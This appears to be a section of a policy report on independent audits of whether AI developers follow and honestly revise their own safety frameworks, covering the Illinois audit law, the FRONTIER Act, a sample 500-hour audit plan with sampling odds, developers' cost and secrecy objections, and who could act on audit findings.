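In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for its assessor. Under the new order, the assessor had to gather evidence, draw samples and run tests independently, and could not rely mainly on what managers said. The order prohibited Facebook from misleading the assessor, required quarterly reports to a new privacy committee of the board, and let the FTC approve or remove the assessor. Facebook still selected and paid the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. That is more than PwC reported for 2015 to 2017, but one company's experience can't show which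 changes led to the additional findings.

### AI audits by late 2026

Few developers seem to have let an outsider check whether they follow their own frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. Neither appears to have published a completed review by early December 2026. Outside testing of models is more common. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government institutes have found problems in models before release, which developers then fixed. But an evaluator can test a model thoroughly without asking whether the company revised its policy to permit the release.

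In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 but had no deadline for completing the audits. The companies also aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance. A company that hires its auditor at the deadline will have little audit work to show the committee a month later.

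#### The Illinois mandate

Illinois is the first state to require audits, under a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the California and New York laws do not require them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to roughly the same large developers as those laws. From January 1, 2028, each developer must publish and follow a framework, justify any material modification within 30 days, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. No audit can therefore cover a full year of these duties before 2029.

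External audits could fill an important gap in California's system, where a company decides whether an edit is material and nobody checks. An auditor in Illinois would almost certainly have to look at some unpublished edits to confirm that a company had published every material modification. But the Illinois act does not require a register of those edits or tell the auditor to sample them, so a lenient auditor might check only that the published revisions came with justifications.

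The act gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not mention interviews. The auditor must explain any material deviation from the act's requirements and describe the evidence examined. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

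The Illinois act also leaves the main problem from Gujarat unsolved, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act prohibits the two from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. It does not require auditor rotation or a second check on auditors' work, so in those respects its safeguards are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat.

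The act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it through fees. Legislators could raise those fees, have the agency assign auditors from an approved list, and use the fee money to pay them.

#### Other laws and proposals

Two other states have begun to decide who may call themselves AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed one measure to develop auditing standards through working groups and another to create a public register that auditors must be on to offer AI audits. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

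An early draft of a bill in Congress would have had a federal AI centre license "independent verification organizations" to audit the largest developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a later version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to a summary in *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. The Illinois act would accept audits under a federal law instead of its own if the federal requirements were at least equivalent.

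Researchers have mostly focused on how thorough audits should be and who should do them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on company statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

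They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, like the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

Homewood and colleagues suggest combining big accounting firms, which know how to check compliance but know little about advanced AI, with specialists such as METR and Apollo Research, which have the opposite strengths. For policy revisions, the accountants' skills may matter more than usual, since much of the work is comparing documents and dates. The specialists would be essential for judging whether the company had a good reason to skip a test.

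### A sample audit of one developer

Suppose a developer records 200 determinations in a year: 4 published revisions, 36 decisions to skip an assessment, and 160 unpublished edits that it classes as minor. An auditor could divide the work as follows:

| What the auditor examines | Number available | Number examined | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published revisions, with drafts | 4 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
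| Decisions to skip an assessment | 36 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Edits classed as minor | 160 | 40, at random | 2 | 80 |
| Events from the company's other records | Unknown | 20, at random | 3 | 60 |
| Staff interviews | Unknown | 12 | 5 | 60 |

The total is 500 hours. A second auditor, chosen by someone other than the developer, would then repeat a random fifth of the work on revisions, skipped assessments and edits, adding 76 hours.

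The auditor would check whether each published revision weakens a requirement for any model, the same test proposed earlier for advance notice. If the company skipped an assessment, the auditor would recalculate the figures behind that decision by applying the company's own method to its training records. If staff had estimated a 3.8-fold rise in effective compute and the auditor got 4.1, the company would have crossed its fourfold threshold and broken its policy, perhaps by mistake.

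Reading all the skipped assessments is worthwhile because nobody else may ever look at them, and each concerns a real model. Minor edits are more numerous and mostly harmless, so a sample is reasonable. Its chance of catching a mistake depends on how many of the 160 edits the company has wrongly classed as minor:

| Wrongly classed edits | Chance that the 40 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
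| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 95% |

If the auditor found no wrongly classed edits in the sample, it could reasonably conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 10 of the 160 were wrongly classed. That would be fairly good evidence of how the company usually classes its edits, but poor evidence about any particular edit. Anthropic published its 2025 footnote on insiders as a numbered revision, so an auditor following this plan would have read it. If a developer had made the same edit without a new version number, the auditor would have had a three-in-four chance of missing it.

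The auditor could improve those odds by also reading edits that look suspicious, such as threshold changes made in the month before a release, and keeping them separate from the random sample. If even one of the 40 was wrongly classed, the auditor should read the other 120, which would take another 240 hours. The sample alone would give only a rough estimate of the total number of mistakes. Two mistakes among the 40 would suggest about 8 among the 160, but the true number could be from 2 to 24.

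The 20 events from other records test whether the register is complete. If 5 per cent of the decisions that belong in it are missing, checking 20 gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. The test can't find a decision that managers made in conversation and never recorded, although an interview might.

The plan would show whether the company followed the specific parts of its policy and which revisions weakened the policy, but it could not show that the policy was adequate, that the company's tests measured what they were supposed to, or that managers had told the truth about their motives.

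An annual report would also come late, since a developer releasing a new model every ten weeks would release about five before the auditor reported. The auditor should therefore review revisions and skipped assessments as they occur and leave only the sampling for the end of the year. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend extra reviews after major changes and want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

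### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about secrecy. An auditor who learns about a company's security may leak the information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting auditors, logging every file they open and making them read sensitive papers on site. The Illinois act explicitly lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. An audit of policy revisions needs far less sensitive material than a full technical audit, since it rarely requires access to a model's weights. AI companies already admit outsiders for security reviews, as Anthropic did to obtain an international certification.

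The fees for the sample audit look manageable. At $500 an hour, 576 hours would cost $288,000, or about 0.06 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. Staff time could cost more, because employees must find documents and attend interviews, and lawyers may want to check what the auditor sees. If the company spent ten hours for every hour the auditor worked, it would need the equivalent of about three full-time employees. That would be a heavy burden for a small developer but not for one with annual revenue above $500 million. Costs would be higher in the first year because the company would not yet have a register.

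The objection that auditing standards are immature is harder to answer. In a commentary on a blueprint for federal AI regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the blueprint's requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those come from older fields such as finance, and nobody has agreed on a version for AI safety.

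This is a good reason to distrust an auditor who certifies that a model is safe or a policy adequate, but a much weaker reason to delay the other two jobs. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI evaluation to notice that a company tested a model after releasing it, or that a new policy omits a safeguard. If a clause is too vague to check, the auditor can report that and the company can rewrite it. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. A trial audit would also show which clauses are too vague.

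### Who could act on a bad finding

An auditor can report a problem but can't order a company to fix it. Who can do so depends on which of the three jobs produced the finding:

| Finding | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke its framework, or failed to justify a material revision | The Attorney General of California, or of Illinois from 2028 | Seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois |
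| The company openly weakened its framework | Its board | Restore the old requirement or delay a release |
| The framework is inadequate | Its board, customers, insurers or legislators | Demand changes, take their business elsewhere or pass a stricter law |

The audit could give California's Attorney General the reason needed to investigate. In Illinois, the report goes to the Attorney General automatically, although a developer's redactions might remove the detail needed to bring a case.

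Nobody outside the company can penalise it under these laws merely for weakening its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification on time. The board is therefore the most important reader of the auditor's finding, and it needs the full report before the company releases a model under the weaker wording. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies delay certain actions until they comply in the most important areas. A developer could apply the same rule to revisions by promising in its framework not to use a weaker requirement until the auditor has reported on it and the board has replied in public. The developer could later delete that promise, but the deletion would also be a revision for the auditor to report.
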